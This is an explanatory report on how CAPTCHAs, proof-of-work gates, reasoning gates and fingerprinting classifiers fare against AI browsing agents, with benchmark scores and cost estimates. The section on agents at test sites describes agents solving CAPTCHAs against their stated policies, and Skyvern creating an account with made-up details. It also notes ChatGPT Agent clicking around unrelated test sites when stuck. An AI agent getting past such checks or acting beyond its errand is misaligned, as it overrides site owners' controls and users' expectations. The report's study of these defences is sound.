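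Newer models solved some of these puzzles within months. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from much of the same team, tested models released in late 2025. The leading ones solved Select Animal every time and Bingo, the puzzle with the swapped cells, 80 to 90% of the time. Bingo allows only a few moves, so a model that has read the grid can check each one.

The full set has held up better. *CAPTCHAARENA* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported in September how three commercial models did on 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 kinds. The table gives their results on five of the kinds and the average over all 20.

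| Puzzle | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Animal | 98% | 91% | 100% | 99% |
| Bingo | 100% | 94% | 48% | 20% |
| Place a dot on an exact spot | 100% | 63% | 16% | 89% |
| Add up the dice | 83% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| Pick the right squares of a picture | 74% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Average of all 20 kinds | 94% | 69% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-5.4's 20% on Bingo looks odd beside the scores of earlier models, but differences in agent software probably explain much of the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues gave the models only screenshots and made them click at exact positions, whereas Liu and colleagues used a program that also lists the page's buttons and fields. Models improve a great deal when trained on such puzzles, with one small model going from 11% to 72%.

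The best score by a general-purpose model rose from 40% to 69% in sixteen months, while people stayed at about 94%. The gap shrank by more than half, but people still scored about 25 percentage points higher.

### Puzzles built on what people still do better

Liu and colleagues set out to replace these puzzles with 27 new kinds. They looked for weaknesses that earlier research on models had reported, and designed puzzles around five of them:

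- **Depth and light.** The visitor finds the shape at the back of a stack, or the pictures whose shadows are physically possible.
- **Motion over time.** The visitor reads a word or counts circles that show up only in a moving image.
- **Exact counts.** The visitor counts holes or half-hidden shapes, and an error of one gives the wrong answer.
- **A changing state.** A die rolls along a path, and the visitor reports which face ends on top.
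- **Precise action.** The visitor drags jigsaw pieces into place or clicks red dots as they appear.

Motion puzzles exploit the fact that a browsing agent usually sees a page as one screenshot before each action. The pattern inside a hidden shape moves differently from the pattern around it, so a person notices the shape at once, but a single frame looks like noise. Such a puzzle may therefore test the agent's software as much as the model's ability. Designers are still pursuing the idea, and *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposed another motion CAPTCHA in September.

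For 25 of the 27 kinds, a script generates each puzzle together with its answer. This prevents a client from reusing stored answers, but a client that learns how to solve one kind of puzzle can still solve new examples of it. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each kind, its score on 20 fresh red-dot puzzles rose from 15% to 100%. Those 17 additional correct answers account for the entire rise in its overall score, from 3.2% to 6.4% of 519 puzzles. The hints made little difference on most other kinds.

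### Eight puzzles for $3,122

People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles in an average of 31 seconds. Six models, all set to reason at length, solved between 0.9% and 5.9%. GPT-5.2 solved the most, at a cost of $3,122. Liu and colleagues conclude that automated attacks on such a CAPTCHA would be ruinously expensive.

GPT-5.2 was so slow and expensive that the researchers ran it on only 135 puzzles, five of each kind. It solved 8 of them, at about $390 each. But agents can use less expensive models. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and solved about 17, or 39 cents per solved puzzle, a thousandth of GPT-5.2's cost.

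A cost of 39 cents would certainly stop a crawler, but whether it deters anyone else depends on what the CAPTCHA protects. By comparison, getting past Meta's phone check costs 8 cents, and getting past WhatsApp's costs $1.02.

Hiring people to solve the CAPTCHAs is still much cheaper. At the wages Dan Woods of F5 earned working for a CAPTCHA-solving service, 31 seconds of work costs about 0.16 cents. If the service keeps two thirds of the price, as it did with reCAPTCHA, the customer pays about half a cent.

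A low pass rate among agents also helps the site regardless of price. If the site turns away any client that fails three times in a row, it blocks 91% of agents with a 3.2% pass rate but only 0.3% of people with an 85% pass rate. Speed is another clue, since the models with the most reasoning took 16 to 77 minutes on a complex puzzle.

On one jigsaw, the agent scrolled around the page and pressed Submit at its sixth step without dragging a piece. More reasoning did little to prevent failures. Raising Gemini 3 Flash from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting improved its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. The software around the model also made only a small difference. Claude Opus 4.5 solved none of the 135 puzzles in one agent program, two in another and six in a third.

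### What screening does to the scores

Liu and colleagues first screened their puzzle types, keeping only those on which Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of 20 examples and people passed more than 90% of a sample of ten. This selection partly explains the models' low score and people's high score.

Chance explains little of Gemini 3 Flash's result. It scored 3.2% on the main set, far below the 30% at which a puzzle could still pass the screening. The other five models did about as badly, though they took no part in the screening. One likely reason is that models tend to fail on the same things. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models on visual reasoning, examined the tasks that at least five of them failed. On the typical such task, 80% of the failing models went wrong for the same reason.

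Models don't all fail on the same puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of five ordinary jigsaws, while Gemini 3 Flash never solved one. A puzzle chosen because one model fails it can therefore be one that another model already solves more than half the time, so a website that relied on this method would have to test its puzzles with every strong model it could get.

The 98.8% also comes from a selected group, testers with computing backgrounds. In a second study, eight people without such backgrounds each tried one puzzle of every kind and passed 85.2% overall. The best two passed 92.6%, and a participant in their eighties passed 66.7%. This group is small, but it resembles the public more closely than the first.

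Even the first group averaged two minutes on the slowest kind of puzzle, which requires finding all the views of the same wire-frame object. Some animated puzzles also download up to 9 megabytes before the visitor can start. At 18 dollars an hour, the average time of 31 seconds is worth 15 cents, more than the price of the 10-cent article in the first section's example.

The screening still makes sense for a website, which needs puzzles that models fail, typical or not. But the 93-point gap was measured on 27 kinds of puzzle chosen because people beat models on them, and only against models from one winter. It is therefore weak evidence of how far people are ahead of models in general.

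### Checking how the client solved it

*HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification; Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) covers ten kinds of more conventional puzzle, such as sliders, jigsaws and ordered icons, under conditions that get harder in stages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on plain puzzles and 79% when the page around them contained clutter and decoys.

Five of the ten kinds of puzzle have a hard version, with tighter tolerances and more confusing choices. Eight have a version that accepts a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fit the intended way of solving the puzzle. This check can reject a client that hardly touched the page, for example, or one that moved pieces in ways the rules forbid. The table compares each version with the plain puzzles of the same kinds.

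| Model | Five kinds, plain | Same five, hard | Eight kinds, plain | Same eight, process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 62% | 88% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 24% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 37% | 66% | 26% |

Individual scores are noisy. The process check can only reject correct answers, so turning it on should never raise a score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 15% to 40% on one kind of puzzle. Opus's 64-point drop is much too large to be explained by noise.

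The fall happened because the check rejected the way Opus operated the page, even though Opus could evidently work out most of the answers. This makes the check more like the scoring systems, with the same risk for people who behave unusually. The main results include no human scores, so they don't show how many people the check would turn away.

### Adding proof of work to the pictures

*NGCAPTCHA* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of gate. The visitor's browser must first solve a proof-of-work puzzle with 16 zero bits. The server then sends six pictures containing optical illusions, and the visitor picks the two or three that match a description. In an informal test, all ten people passed on their first attempt, in five to seven seconds including the computation. GPT-5.1 and two older OpenAI models never picked the right pictures.

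Random guessing would succeed about once in 35 attempts, so a score of exactly zero suggests either that the researchers ran few trials or that the illusions reliably misled these models.

Ding and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 10¹¹ hashes, and several days of computing, to get through the gate 100,000 times. But at 65,536 hashes for each 16-bit puzzle, the total is 6.6 billion, about fifteen times less. The small cloud machine in Tavis Ormandy's calculation could compute that many in under an hour for about one cent. The proof of work adds almost nothing to the price of an attack, so the gate depends on the pictures. The researchers expect better models to weaken that part, and they note that blind visitors can't use it.

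### What newer models still misread

Nobody seems to have published scores on the Next-Gen puzzles for models released since summer 2026. The closest evidence, from tests of visual perception, is mixed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is a set of 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one of several models got wrong in four tries between May and July 2026. By November, the best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions they were given.

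A set of questions chosen because models got them wrong lost most of its difficulty in about four months. But the screening was much looser than for the Next-Gen puzzles, since a question qualified if one model got it wrong once, and the questions involve no dragging or motion. They are therefore weak evidence of how quickly models would come to solve an interactive puzzle.

Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Extra reasoning again helped little. Their consistency measure counts a group of four similar questions as solved only if the model gets all of them right four times in a row. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its score on this measure by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. The five best models averaged 86%. The shortfall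 matters for a user who relies on an agent, but much less for a gate that lets a client try again.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a far lower result. The benchmark contains 2,876 picture questions that three people all answered correctly, excluding those that were too easy for models. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, and only 27.5% of those that involve counting.

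The same model answered 96.8% of Kelly and colleagues' questions on a single try. Both teams chose questions that people find easy, so much of the difference in scores must come from how they chose them. Su and colleagues warn that their scores describe the questions they kept and do not estimate how often models err in everyday use. As of November 2026, it seems that a determined designer could still find pictures that are easy for people but that the best models misread.

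Not all of those pictures would make good CAPTCHAs. In one, the task is to count the rings that have the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, and few people would count that many rings to read an article.

GPT-6 Astra has also outperformed people at judging positions and distances, another supposed human strength. In *FlowBench* (2026), it correctly identified which object was closer or further left 94% of the time, against 87% for people. On questions with a distance limit, such as how many objects lie near another, it scored 86% against 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the exact margins are uncertain. Even so, a CAPTCHA that asks visitors to judge distance could now be easier for AI agents than for people.

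In August, *CAP* (2026) found that steps that depend on sight were still a major bottleneck for browsing agents on ordinary web pages.

### How long a gap in skill lasts

When agents are bad at a puzzle, each success costs more because the failed attempts also cost money. Gemini 3 Flash spent about 1.25 cents on each attempt at the Next-Gen puzzles and passed 3.2% of the time, so a success cost 39 cents. If a model with the same price per attempt passed 69% of the time, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did on the older kinds of puzzle, a success would cost 1.8 cents, about a twentieth as much, with no change to the site.

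Requiring several puzzles, as von Ahn and colleagues suggested in 2003, restores the gap between people and agents only temporarily. When people solve 94% of puzzles and agents solve 69%, requiring four correct answers out of five admits 97% of people and 51% of agents, and everybody has to attempt five puzzles. Where models outperform people, as on most of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, requiring several correct answers rejects a larger share of people than of machines.

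A site could instead withdraw each kind of puzzle as soon as a new model learned to solve it. The scripts only produce new examples of existing kinds, so a person has to invent each new kind, and the designers then have to test it on people and on the strongest models. Meanwhile, general training keeps improving the models at no extra cost to the attacker. Designers can also test only against models that already exist. The evidence so far suggests that a new kind of puzzle may last from a few months to more than a year, and nobody can predict how long.

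Each new kind of CAPTCHA also has to be easy enough for someone in their eighties to solve in half a minute, and there are fewer and fewer such tasks that models can't do.

As long as models can't solve a redesigned CAPTCHA, it stops some agents more than others. Someone opening fake accounts in bulk can pay a solving service about half a cent per puzzle. A company that runs a browsing agent for ordinary customers presumably won't use such a service, so its agent would have to stop and hand the puzzle to its user, who would spend 15 cents' worth of time on it.

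## Browsing agents on protected websites

When a user asks a browsing agent to buy a train ticket, the model chooses a web address and a real browser opens it. If Anubis protects the site, the browser receives the proof-of-work page, runs the program on it and collects the pass, as it would for a person. The model takes no part in this and at most receives a waiting page before the page it requested. At difficulty 5, a typical browser takes about two seconds to do the work, which costs less than a thousandth of a cent on a rented server.

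The model matters when a page asks for something the browser can't do by itself. At each step, the agent's software shows the model a screenshot or a list of the page's buttons and fields, the model picks an action, and the browser carries it out. The agent can treat a checkbox like any other button. If it meets a picture puzzle, it can try to solve it or stop and ask its user. If a check only scores the visitor, the agent has nothing to do and carries on while the check's provider evaluates the browser.

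Most chatbots usually fetch pages with simple requests and don't run the programs on them. For this reason, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues left the ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity out of their tests of agents on protected sites in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. Anubis will therefore usually block a chatbot that is reading one page for one person, but admit a browsing agent doing the same task.

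### The user's browser or the operator's

A local agent runs on the user's own machine, and a cloud agent runs on its operator's servers. This difference affects almost everything a site can detect about the agent.

| | Local agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The user's | A data centre's, or a home connection that the operator pays to use |
| Browser | The user's own, or another on the same machine | One of many similar copies on the operator's servers |
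| Cookies and logins | Often the user's | Separate ones, which the operator stores |
| Who does the proof of work | The user's processor | The operator's processor |

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, is a local agent. According to Anthropic, it shares the browser's login state, so it can open any site the user has already signed in to. OpenAI offers both local and remote agents. Its cloud browser runs remotely with its own cookies, while OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser on the user's computer and an extension that can work in a Chrome session where the user is already signed in.

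A score-based check is likely to favour a local agent, which can use its user's history, over a cloud agent that connects from a data centre with none. Some cloud agents do identify themselves, however. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the company's cloud browser signs its requests so that sites can verify where they come from.

### What developers want their agents to do at a CAPTCHA

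Anthropic states that when Claude meets a login page or a CAPTCHA in Chrome, it pauses and asks the user to handle it. OpenAI has moved towards the same policy. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task might stop if a site presented a CAPTCHA, and users were to keep to public sites that needed no login or payment. By August OpenAI had changed this, so that the agent asks the user to take over when it gets stuck. The company adds that each website decides whether to admit the cloud browser. That month, a reviewer testing the feature for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* had to log in manually to a site with a CAPTCHA.

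Browser Use and Skyvern, two companies that sell cloud agents, both document their own systems for solving CAPTCHAs, according to Ousat and colleagues. By contrast, Comet, the browser from the AI search company Perplexity, declined to fill in or submit any login form in the same tests, citing concerns about bypassing authentication.

An agent's behaviour may differ from its stated policy. In July 2025, Reddit users posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ticking Cloudflare's box to confirm that it was not a robot, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025). Nobody had independently confirmed the screenshots at the time. In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues saw Claude for Chrome solve a CAPTCHA with one model, though it refused in 20 other attempts, sometimes citing its safety guidelines. They had instructed the agent to get through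 challenges as a person would, which may explain why it didn't always refuse.

A CAPTCHA therefore works partly as a request, which holds back only the agents whose developers choose to respect it.

### Ten test sites and six agents

Fayolle and colleagues built ten copies of a simple website with a clock and a short form. One copy had no protection, and each of the others had a different defence or combination of defences. To succeed, a client had to get into the site and submit the form with an identifier that changed on every visit, which showed that it had used the live page.

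Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the sites received 1,449 test visits. Six agents made 1,079 of them. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI (a crawler that uses a language model) ran locally, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, and the researchers tried Browser Use both ways. Simple fetching programs and scripted browsers made another 330 visits, and the researchers made the remaining 40 themselves.

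The table shows how many tools of each type got through. An agent counts as getting through if it succeeded with any model or mode the researchers tried.

| Defence | Simple fetchers (3) | Scripted browsers (3) | Agents (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file asking AI crawlers to stay out | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Blocking clients by the name they give | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Anubis | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
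| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Prosopo, Anubis and both kinds of rule | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's blocking and both kinds of rule | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Anubis stopped every client without a browser and let through every client with one. The researchers suspect that it also recognised the simple fetchers by their default names. Cloudflare's free blocking let the same fetchers in, apparently because it blocks only known data centres and they connected from a university network.

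With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every defence. With Claude Opus 4.5, OpenClaw again passed them all, but Claude for Chrome failed at Prosopo. Fayolle and colleagues say that it found the right place to click but did not manage to click it. They also counted refusals as failures, so the result may reflect policy as well as skill.

Both combinations of defences stopped all six simple tools, which is a good result for a site that wants to keep out scripts. But three agents passed one combination and five passed the other, so a site using either would block older kinds of automation without separating people from machines.

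The entries record whether a tool ever got in, but not how often. The defences and agents ran on their default settings, except that the modes some agents advertise for avoiding detection were turned on. Those modes often made the agents easier to detect. Stricter site settings might have stopped more agents, and newer models might have passed more of the puzzles.

Some agents behaved badly when they got stuck. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page endlessly, and it tried to create an account on Prosopo's own website with made-up details. When ChatGPT Agent couldn't pass Turnstile, it sometimes went to the other test sites and clicked buttons, as if that might let it in. In a few cases agents left the test sites. None of this did any harm, but users who send an agent to buy a ticket presumably don't expect it to open accounts elsewhere on their behalf.

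### The same checks on older sites

Ousat and colleagues tested eight agents on login forms protected by seven versions of four defences: hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile. Six of the agents ran as their developers supply them, and each of these six attempted each login 20 times.

The results varied far more between agents than between puzzles. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern often passed hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2, helped by their developers' solving systems. Manus, a general-purpose cloud agent, failed all 20 attempts at each defence. It often found and clicked the CAPTCHA but couldn't complete the challenge.

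Only one agent, NanoBrowser, an extension that works inside a real user's Chrome, consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. On Fayolle and colleagues' sites, however, five of the six agents passed the same check, as did plain scripted browsers.

The age of the sites may explain the difference. reCAPTCHA v3 relies partly on a site's past traffic, so Ousat and colleagues had kept their pages public for more than eight months before the final tests, while Fayolle and colleagues' sites had been recording traffic for about three weeks. Fayolle and colleagues' university network may also have looked trustworthy. If so, the older pages are a better guide to what an agent would encounter on an established website.

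In another experiment, Ousat and colleagues ran Browser Use and Skyvern with four language models each in a browser that already had a good reputation. Each combination of agent and model made 100 login attempts. Between 55% and 99% succeeded, depending on the model, and the failures came from agents that didn't finish the form. Google's check classified every completed login as human, with a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, regardless of the model.

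### Recognising agents by their traits

A site that can't stop agents with a puzzle might still recognise them. Fayolle and colleagues recorded three layers of technical traits for each visit:

- **The network.** The client's address shows which company or household connection it came from.
- **The encrypted connection.** The client's opening message lists the encryption methods it supports, and these differ between programs.
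- **The browser.** A program on the page can read details such as the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits, then used it to identify the tool behind each remaining visit. The table gives its average accuracy over ten runs.

| Layers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network | 59.6% |
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network and encrypted connection | 80.6% |
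| Browser | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Using the network and the encrypted connection, the classifier recognised cloud agents perfectly. It still confused local agents with other traffic from the same machines, including the researchers' own visits. A local agent uses its owner's internet connection and often an ordinary copy of Chrome, so these two layers can look the same whether the owner or the agent is visiting. A site can check both layers before it sends a page, but it has to run a program in the visitor's browser to check the third layer.

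The 99.3% score is weak evidence that the classifier recognises people, because only about eight of the roughly 274 visits in each test set came from a person. A classifier that mistook all eight for agents could still have scored 97%. This one made almost no mistakes of any kind, but all the human visits came from the researchers themselves, using two Linux laptops. The local agents ran on the same laptops, which is a strength, because the classifier couldn't tell a person from an agent just by recognising a different computer. However, the tests included no unfamiliar phones, old tablets or browsers with strict privacy settings.

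Even with a small error rate, a classifier could flag many humans on a real site. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a day, 1% of them from agents, and the classifier mislabels 0.7% of agent visits and 0.7% of human visits. It would catch 993 agent visits but also flag 693 human visits, so about four in ten flagged visits would be human.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) used a much larger human group and added a fourth layer, behaviour. They built a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Seven agents, including Claude, Comet, Manus and two from OpenAI, each completed 1,000 tasks, and 56 students completed 546 runs on their own computers.

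Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many clients of each kind a classifier finds with how often its labels are right, out of a perfect 1. A classifier using only browser traits scored 0.82, because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same computer. One using the client's typing, scrolling and pointer movements scored 0.999. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly than any agent.

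However, the students never used the computers that the researchers' agents ran on. Wang and colleagues warn that human and agent browsers could overlap in practice, even though they didn't in their data. Neither study tested the hardest case for a site, an agent working on a stranger's computer when the classifier has only human browsing data from that computer.

Classifying visitors by their behaviour also takes time. A classifier that used behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, roughly the time in which most agents finished the whole task. Adding browser traits cut this to about one minute. A site can't use such a check before letting a visitor in, and a visitor who opens one article may leave before the classification is done.

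Behaviour alone also generalised poorly, scoring between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. Adding browser traits raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. A shop could probably train such a classifier on its own pages, but might have to retrain it whenever the pages changed or an agent's developer released an update.

Wang and colleagues also enabled Cloudflare's free AI-bot controls on their site. These fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare, which lists it as a known bot. The other six agents finished their tasks. On Fayolle and colleagues' sites, ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests and the only one that never got past Turnstile. They attribute this to some feature of its requests, which may not be the signature. But if sites mostly block agents that identify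 themselves, developers have a reason to stop identifying them.

### One errand costs about the same either way

Suppose someone wants a train ticket, and the site requires proof of work at difficulty 5 and one picture puzzle. A traveller who buys the ticket without an agent waits two seconds for the proof of work and spends 20 seconds on the puzzle. At 18 dollars an hour, that time is worth 11 cents. If an agent buys the ticket and its model solves the puzzle, passing both checks costs about 4 cents, based on the cost per puzzle of Teoh and colleagues' solver. If the agent hands the puzzle back, the traveller still spends 20 seconds on it, worth 10 cents, and has to be available when the agent reaches it.

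All these amounts are tiny compared with the value of the ticket. As with the 10-cent article in the first section, any uniform price high enough to deter the agent would also deter the traveller.

The agent isn't unusually fast either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most agents took up to three minutes per task, and Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight. The agents in Ousat and colleagues' study took 56 to 206 seconds on average to log in to a site, which most people could do faster. A limit of ten requests a second would not affect them.

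The computation required depends instead on how much a client takes. Someone who sends ten thousand agents to buy ten thousand tickets has to pass the barrier ten thousand times, unless one pass covers many purchases. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded the uninvited traffic to their sites over four months, excluding the weeks of their own tests. They found search engines, AI crawlers and security scanners, but no clear match with any agent they had studied. This is unsurprising, since nobody had sent an agent there, but it fits the view that agents visit on request while crawlers come unprompted.

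Proof of work is less of a burden for someone using an agent than for someone browsing in person, though. The burden on a person is mostly the wait, because two seconds of attention are worth about a cent and the computation costs almost nothing. A user who does something else while an agent browses doesn't notice the wait, and may use the agent for things they wouldn't have bothered to do themselves. A person comparing prices might visit three shops and wait six seconds in all. An agent might visit fifty and compute for 100 seconds, which still costs about three hundredths of a cent. The shops receive about seventeen times as many visits, perhaps for a single sale.

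Although site owners could reasonably reply that they wanted the gate to solve this problem, it is a problem of volume, and limiting each user's visits would address it without determining whether a person or a program made them.

### What the agent itself costs to run

Fayolle and colleagues note, in favour of cost barriers, that agents can get past gates that stop scripts but need an advanced model and a complete browser, which are expensive at scale. They argue that this expense limits large deployments to well-funded operators for now.

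In Ousat and colleagues' measurements, Browser Use with the small model GPT-4o-mini needed 77 seconds and about 32,000 tokens per login attempt. The tokens cost about 0.64 cents at an assumed price of 20 cents per million. The browser's processor time adds only about 0.02 cents if it keeps one core busy. The table compares the cost of a million login attempts with the cost of passing a gate a million times.

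| What the client pays for | Cost of a million |
|---|---|
| Proof of work at difficulty 5 | $1.39 |
| CAPTCHAs through a solving service, at $2 per thousand | $2,000 |
| Login attempts by an agent | about $6,600 |

The agent thus costs its operator thousands of times as much as the proof of work. In the example from the first section, a page was worth 0.05 cents to a crawler. Even an agent that used a tenth as many tokens to read a page would spend slightly more than that, so using agents to copy a whole site makes little sense at these prices.

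The argument is sound for crawling, but it doesn't apply to a person who wants one ticket or one article, or to a ticket reseller who stands to make fifty dollars. Even an article worth 10 cents to its reader justifies spending 0.66 cents on an agent. Fayolle and colleagues expect the gap between agents and ordinary scrapers to narrow as agents get cheaper. And if one pass covers a thousand pages, the operator may need the agent only once per pass, which divides its cost per page by a thousand too.

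Agent operators sometimes limit use themselves. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, subscribers could start 40 tasks a month on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro. Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested this agent, which has since been discontinued. The quota limited each user much more tightly than any proof-of-work gate does, although one task can involve many pages. A person who runs an open-source agent on their own computer has no such quota and pays only for the model.

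## Charging agents in model tokens or money

The language model is the most expensive part of running a browsing agent. In the previous section's estimate, one login attempt cost about 0.66 cents, nearly all of it for the model. Proof of work costs less than a thousandth of a cent. Two research groups have therefore designed gates that make a client use a language model, and several companies now help websites charge agents money.

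*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes word puzzles that make a model write a lot of text, which its operator pays for by the token. The puzzles are meant to throttle agents that overload sites or copy their content in bulk, so the gate admits any agent that solves the puzzle, whatever its purpose.

### Choosing a puzzle for a language model

Kumar and colleagues set four criteria for such a gate:

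- Asymmetry: the site can make and check a puzzle cheaply, but solving it is expensive.
- Scale: the site can produce billions of different puzzles at low running cost.
- Robustness: clients can't avoid the cost through web searches, solver programs, memorised answers or hired workers, and checking an answer doesn't expose the server to attack.
- Compatibility: the site can adjust the difficulty, and agents that read only text or use small models can still get in.

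By these criteria, CAPTCHAs fail because solving services and image models can solve them cheaply, and because text-only agents can't see the pictures. Proof of work fails because graphics cards and hijacked computers make it cheap, and because some agents can't run the program. Those are mainly agents that call a service directly, since a browser runs the program automatically.

Kumar and colleagues also considered other tasks for models, but each has a drawback. To check a programming exercise, the site has to run a stranger's code on its own server. Ordinary software can solve logic puzzles without a model, and experts have to write good science questions by hand.

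The chosen puzzle is a kind of acrostic. The client answers clues from different subjects and joins the first letters of the answers to form a hidden word. In one easy puzzle, the answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which spell "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and more obscure clues.

To set the difficulty, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini write sample puzzles and gave them to three models of increasing ability: GPT-4o, o3-mini itself and o3. If weaker models solved a puzzle meant only for the strongest, o3-mini made the next one harder. GPT-4o solved 75% of the easy samples and none of the hard ones, while o3 solved 87.5% of the easy samples and 30.1% of the hard ones.

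A model then followed the samples to write puzzles in bulk from randomly chosen words and subjects, and another model checked that each had a solution. The site stores the puzzles with their answers, so it can check a reply by comparing two words. It can set several puzzles and require a minimum number of correct answers.

### Nine tokens to one

OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write one of the hardest puzzles. DeepSeek R1, the model that needed the most tokens, used about 46,000 to reach a correct answer. Kumar and colleagues report this as 9.2 times as many. The ratio averaged 6.4 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

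This advantage is small compared with the 65,536 to one of a 16-bit hash puzzle. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, writing a billion of the hardest word puzzles would cost about $9.8 million. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that writing the puzzles costs more than they would like, and they expect large companies to supply them to smaller sites.

The advantage may also depend on how the site handles wrong answers. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, reasoning models used 4,400 tokens per puzzle on average and got 51% right. One attempt takes roughly as many tokens as writing a hard puzzle, so repeated failures probably account for much of the 46,000 tokens. If the site wrote a new puzzle after each failure, it would use nearly as many tokens as the agent. Reusing puzzles would save money, but one client could then pass its answers to others.

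### People need another way in

Ten people tried the gate without help from a language model. Two got in without internet access, after 11 and a half minutes on average, and six got in with it, after 11 minutes. Agents got in on all ten attempts with o3-mini and all ten with o3. When they worked through a web page, they took about two and a half minutes with o3-mini and nearly five with o3. When they called the service directly, they took 30 seconds with o3-mini and 17 with o3.

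The agents in this test almost certainly wrote far fewer than 46,000 tokens, because writing that many in 17 seconds would require 2,700 tokens a second. The highest cost and the fastest times therefore probably come from puzzles of very different difficulty, and a site would have to choose between them.

Kumar and colleagues take the human results as evidence that hired workers can't bypass the gate. Dan Woods of F5 earned about 18 cents an hour solving CAPTCHAs, and at that wage an 11-minute attempt costs 3.3 cents. If six in ten attempts succeed and the service keeps two thirds of the price, a customer would pay about 17 cents per pass. That is expensive for a crawler but not for somebody opening fake WhatsApp accounts, which cost $1.02 each to verify by phone. Outside the experiment, a worker could also ask a chatbot for help.

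For an ordinary reader, 11 minutes at $18 an hour is worth $3.30, far more than the 10-cent article in the first section's example. The gate admits agents and turns people away, so Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people log in instead, or use a device that can prove cryptographically that it is genuine. But an agent working in its user's signed-in browser might be able to skip the puzzle the same way. The token cost would then fall mainly on agents without access to a person's account.

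### What 46,000 tokens cost

Kumar and colleagues count tokens instead of dollars because companies set token prices partly for commercial reasons. But whether the gate deters anyone depends on its cost in dollars. The table uses three assumed prices, starting with the 20 cents per million tokens used for a small model in the previous section.

| Price per million tokens | Solving one of the hardest puzzles | Writing it | Solving a million |
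|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 0.9 cents | 0.1 cents | $9,200 |
| $2 | 9.2 cents | 1 cent | $92,000 |
| $10 | 46 cents | 4.9 cents | $460,000 |

At $2 per million tokens, passing the gate would cost about 9 cents. That is 184 times what a page is worth to the crawler in the first section, so crawling would not be worthwhile. A reader who sent an agent to get the 10-cent article would spend nearly all of the article's value on the gate. A ticket reseller who stands to make $50 would still pay. If one pass covered 1,000 pages, the crawler's cost would fall to 0.009 cents a page, and crawling would be worthwhile again.

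The cost would fall as models improve. In 2025, some puzzles could be solved only by o3, which succeeded less than a third of the time. A stronger model would presumably need fewer attempts. If it solved each of these puzzles on the first try, using about 5,000 tokens, the cost at $2 per million tokens would drop from 9.2 cents to 1 cent.

Cheaper tokens would reduce the cost further. If token prices fell to a tenth of their current level, a site could restore the original cost by setting ten times as many puzzles. Writing the puzzles would cost the site no more than before, because its own tokens would be cheaper too. But unless models also generated tokens faster, an agent that now needs five minutes would need fifty, and its user would probably give up on the site.

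### Telling agents from scripts

Xu and Li designed their test, Proof-of-Agentness, to keep scripts out of services built for agents. It checks whether a language model helped interpret information, choose an action or write a response. Unlike a reasoning gate, the test is meant to require little computation from an agent.

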